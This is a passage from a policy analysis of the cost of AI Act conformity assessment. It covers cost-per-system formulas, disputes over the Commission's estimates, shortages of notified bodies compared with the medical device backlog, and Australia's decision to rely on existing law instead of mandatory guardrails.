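cost per system = F ÷ n + v

Here F is €545,600 and v is €37,500. A developer with one product pays more than six times as much per system as a developer with ten. A company whose existing quality management system already satisfied the Act would pay €37,500 for its first system. The dispute over how far companies' existing quality management systems satisfy the Act therefore affects the estimated cost per system far more than the price of a bias test does.

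Repeat assessments add to the cost of each system. If a developer replaced the underlying model every year and each replacement counted as a substantial modification, the system would need three more assessments in the four years. Repeating the initial work and the verification each time would add €34,500 and nearly double v.

Delay can cost more than all of this. A firm that expects sales of €100,000 a month and waits six months for a certificate postpones €600,000 of revenue while still paying its engineers.

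### Where the large figures come from

DataGuidance reports that the study for the Commission also estimated an average annual cost of about €30,000 per AI product, or 17% of the investment in it. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, then put the cost to the European economy at more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS thinks the centre reached this figure by applying the 17% to all investment in AI.

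CEPS called the €30 billion estimate grossly exaggerated. The 17% figure applies only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total, and only to companies that don't already meet any of the requirements. Counting only high-risk systems would reduce the estimate to €3 billion. Ben Mueller, who wrote the centre's paper, had argued earlier that month that the debate depends on what fraction of systems will count as high-risk. That fraction does matter, but it would have to be close to 100% for his total to be right.

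The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which makes the industry's case, estimates that a 50-person firm making an AI tool for a regulated product would pay €320,000 to €600,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. The lower end is believable for a firm that has to build a quality management system from scratch, but it is not a typical cost for every high-risk system.

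### The estimates behind the 2026 amendment

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the analysis behind the July 2026 amendment, repeats the 2021 maximum cost estimate of about €10,000 for companies that follow standard business procedures. Its main new estimate is of the extra cost of complying without harmonised standards. The Commission received 44 responses to its survey of members of the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme in which companies pledge to follow parts of the Act early. Nearly half came from companies with more than 750 employees.

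Of those who answered the question on standards, 20% expected their costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% by 50% to 80%, and 27% by 20% to 50%. The rest gave no figure. The exact percentages fit only 15 or 30 answers, so some companies must have skipped the question. The Commission put the average increase at 34% and concluded that postponing the duties until standards were ready would save €68 million to €204 million a year.

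The document does not show how it calculated the average, but this sum produces it:

0.20 × 80% + 0.133 × 65% + 0.267 × 35% + 0.40 × 0% ≈ 34%

The last term treats every company that gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving them out gives about 57%, which would raise the annual saving to between €113 million and €340 million. The postponement may therefore have helped developers more than the Commission claimed, although there were too few answers to support either figure well.

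The Commission estimated that its proposal would save a total of €297 million to €433 million a year. More than half of that, €223 million, came from ending companies' general duty to train their staff in AI, which has little to do with conformity assessment. Abolishing registration for exempt systems would have saved €100 per company and at most €148,500 a year across the EU, but legislators kept the requirement and shortened the form. The Commission also calculated that about 7,000 more companies could use a simplified quality management system. It did not estimate the savings from this change, which may be the most useful relief for small firms.

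The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided". That seems fair, because the Commission put a monetary value only on the benefits to companies and authorities. It acknowledged that postponement would delay the protection of people's rights and judged the delay proportionate.

Some of the cost also comes from overlap with other laws, and a cheaper bias test would not reduce that part. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a white paper based on interviews with companies, found that they struggled most with overlaps between the AI Act and the rules for medical devices, machinery and financial services. It adds that small firms often find it hard to work out which rules apply to them.

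### How a legal deadline creates a shortage

Assessors can be in short supply at first even where there would eventually be enough of them. An assessor cannot apply to become a notified body until its country has a notifying authority, and many EU countries missed the August 2025 deadline to designate one. An assessor also has little reason to hire specialists before it knows which standards they will use, and the standards bodies missed their own August 2025 deadline.

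Without standards, developers of biometric systems cannot assess their own products and must apply to outside assessors. Late standards therefore also increase applications while those assessors are still waiting for permission to start.

Suppose 300 systems need certificates by a fixed date and the notified bodies can together finish ten a month. The work will take 30 months. If they can start only 12 months before the date, 180 systems will still be waiting when the duties begin, and the last will wait another 18 months. The backlog can also recur four years later, when certificates issued around the same time expire and their renewals compete with new products for the same staff.

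Under the Commission's 2025 proposal to the European Parliament and Council, the duties would have started once standards or other support were available, or on a final date at the latest. Legislators chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for, but the duties could start before the standards are ready if the standards are delayed again. Consumer groups had opposed slowing the work down because companies might stop investing in compliance. That risk is real, since a company that prepared early for August 2026 has paid for its work and gained no advantage over a rival that waited.

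### The medical device backlog

The EU has already had this problem with medical devices. In 2017 it adopted stricter rules for devices and diagnostic tests, such as those used in laboratories. The rules required more clinical evidence from manufacturers and, at the same time, more supervision of notified bodies. Europe has more than 38,000 of these manufacturers, 90% of them small or medium-sized.

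According to the European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), the results were bottlenecks at notified bodies, longer certification, higher costs and fewer devices on the market. Legislators extended the transition to avoid shortages in hospitals. Under certain conditions, high-risk devices now have until December 2027 to meet the new rules, and medium-risk devices have until December 2028. Legislators extended the deadlines for diagnostic tests twice, and the lower-risk tests now have until December 2029, twelve years after the rules became law.

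The Commission also blames the design of the procedures. Notified bodies must audit manufacturers every year and recertify devices periodically, whatever the risk or the company's record. Renewals come in waves and take staff away from new devices. The Commission has proposed auditing every two years where there are no concerns, replacing recertification with a lighter review, and letting notified bodies approve several planned changes at once.

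MedTech Dive reports that the reform would also set timelines for conformity assessments. The European Parliament puts the expected savings at €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion in administrative savings. The changes were still proposals when experts reviewed them at a September 2026 conference described in RAPS's *Convergence* (2026).

Lighter checks for companies with a good record would free assessors for riskier work, and this could also hold for AI. However, the Commission also argues that unannounced audits on a fixed schedule add little when a manufacturer consistently complies. PIP, the breast implant maker, seemed to comply for years because it knew when its auditors were coming, so a clean record should count for less without surprise visits.

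Device assessors will soon have to examine AI as well. The Commission proposed in December 2025 to take medical devices out of the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk rules, but legislators agreed in May 2026 to keep them in, as Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* explains. The device reform could still reduce assessors' work by changing how software is classified. A program that no longer needed a notified body under device law would also stop being high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, so assessors would not have to examine it under either law.

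### AI tools for assessors

Assessors could also work faster by using AI. At a Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) conference in Barcelona in November 2026, one panel discussed how notified bodies and manufacturers use AI, according to RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments*. RAPS's *Experts* reports that speakers on another panel said specialised tools can save device companies time and money on regulatory work, but have significant limitations and need subject experts in control. A third panel warned against relying on AI too much, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*.

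These are practitioners' judgements rather than measurements, and the savings in time and money are the companies' own. If manufacturers can write technical files faster but notified bodies cannot read them faster, the queue for assessment will get longer.

How much AI could help depends on which part of the work it speeds up. If it makes a share s of an assessment k times as fast, the number of assessments that the same staff can do rises by this factor:

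1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

If reading documents takes 60% of an assessor's time and AI halves that reading time, assessors can work about 1.43 times as fast. The notified bodies in the earlier example could then finish 14 systems a month instead of 10 and clear the queue in 21 months instead of 30. If reading took no time, they would still need 12 months for the site visits, tests, interviews and decisions. AI that also ran the tests would reduce that time further.

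Cross-checking is probably the best use of automated tools in assessment. A tool could compare every figure in a 3,000-page technical file with the test logs and computing bills, and an assessor could confirm each mismatch in minutes. The mismatches the tool misses are more dangerous, because an assessor in a hurry will have no reason to look for them. Notified bodies could measure how often the tool misses errors by planting some in old files and counting how many it finds.

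### Australia's case for relying on existing law

Money and the supply of assessors affect how fast a country can introduce compulsory checks, but Australia's government questioned whether it needed them at all. In December 2025, Industry Minister Tim Ayres said that the ten guardrails were on hold and that existing law would govern AI in the short term while the government decided on their future. Johnson (2025) reports in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* that businesses, particularly large technology companies, had raised concerns. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had also suggested a pause. Ed Husic, the minister behind the guardrails, had lost his post by the time of Ayres's announcement.

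Critics add other motives. Goldenfein and colleagues link the decision to the National AI Plan's main goal of attracting investment in data centres. In *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) point out that the decision coincided with the start of the Trump presidency. These motives may explain the timing, but they do not make the government's argument wrong.

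The argument against a new regime is that much of the harm from AI is already illegal. An employer that discriminates through software can break the same law as one that discriminates through a manager, and a firm that lies about its product's accuracy can break consumer law. The government can fill any gaps case by case. This approach, which the Productivity Commission also favours, spares developers the fixed costs of a new regime, including those whose products would never have harmed anyone.

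Nagrath (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* that compliance costs and possible fines in the EU could also deter American investment in AI. Australia has more reason than the EU to worry about foreign suppliers because its market is smaller. Bello y Villarino and Fraser, who criticise the government's plan, accept that Australia has limited influence over AI.

### Harms that are hard to prove afterwards

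Existing law works best when people know they have been harmed and who harmed them. Bello y Villarino and Fraser argue that AI often makes this very hard, because the systems are complex, act partly on their own and produce results that are hard to explain. Australian courts have had almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination, consumer or administrative law. As a result, companies cannot find out what existing law requires of them and have little to fear if they are careless.

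An invented example shows how weak the deterrent can be. A biased hiring tool wrongly rejects 10,000 people, each of whom loses €5,000. If 5% of them suspect the tool, 20% of those complain, and 10% of the complaints succeed, the share of victims who receive compensation is:

0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.1%

The harm is €50 million, but the developer can expect to pay about €50,000. That is less than the lowest CEPS figure for a new quality management system. A class action or a determined regulator could raise that amount, but either would need evidence from inside the company.

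Goldenfein and colleagues similarly argue that the government's confidence in existing law would be more credible if it had a clear plan for overdue reforms to privacy, consumer protection and automated decisions by government. Progress on some of those reforms has since consisted mostly of promises.

Compulsion alone does not ensure that non-compliance is detected. New York City made bias audits compulsory, but few employers published one. If a government will not pay for inspectors, developers bear the full cost of the paperwork while the public gets little in return. Compulsory duties can, however, reliably create evidence. Technical files and logs make existing law more useful because a court or an equality body can examine them. The case for compulsory records is therefore stronger than the case for compulsory certificates, whose value depends on the quality of the assessor.

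### Options in between

Voluntary schemes are the cheapest alternative to imposing a general duty or relying entirely on lawsuits, and they let companies and assessors practise before the law applies. But they can attract the companies with the weakest products, as TRUSTe's privacy seal did. They also depend on political support. Australia's voluntary standard lasted about a year before new guidance replaced it.

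Governments can also set conditions for the AI they buy. They can require test results and access to the system without a new law, and can withhold payment if the supplier does not cooperate. Bello y Villarino and Fraser note that the US government has kept strong safeguards for federal use of AI while opposing most state rules for private use. In Australia they count at least 21 mandatory or nearly mandatory policies on AI in government, which suggests that government buyers need to agree on one set of conditions. These conditions would affect a private use, such as a supermarket's hiring tool, only if the supplier also sold the same tool to public agencies.

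Under sector rules, regulators who know the field do the checks, which could reduce the overlaps that companies complain about. The EU is moving this way for regulated products. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* lets the Commission limit AI Act duties that a product law already matches, provided that overall protection does not fall. This suits medical devices and lifts, which had safety assessors long before they used AI. Hiring has no equivalent assessors, so a country that relied only on sector rules would leave out one of the uses where people are least able to detect harm themselves.

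A country could phase in compulsory duties, requiring records and self-assessment first and adding outside assessment for each use once that use had a standard and enough assessors. This avoids a queue for assessors, but people go without the outside check in the meantime, and companies may expect the government to postpone each deadline. Australia could also accept technical files prepared for the EU. A developer that sells in both places would already have paid most of the fixed cost, so the Australian duty would add little. A start-up that sells only in Australia would still pay the full cost unless it could use a simplified file.
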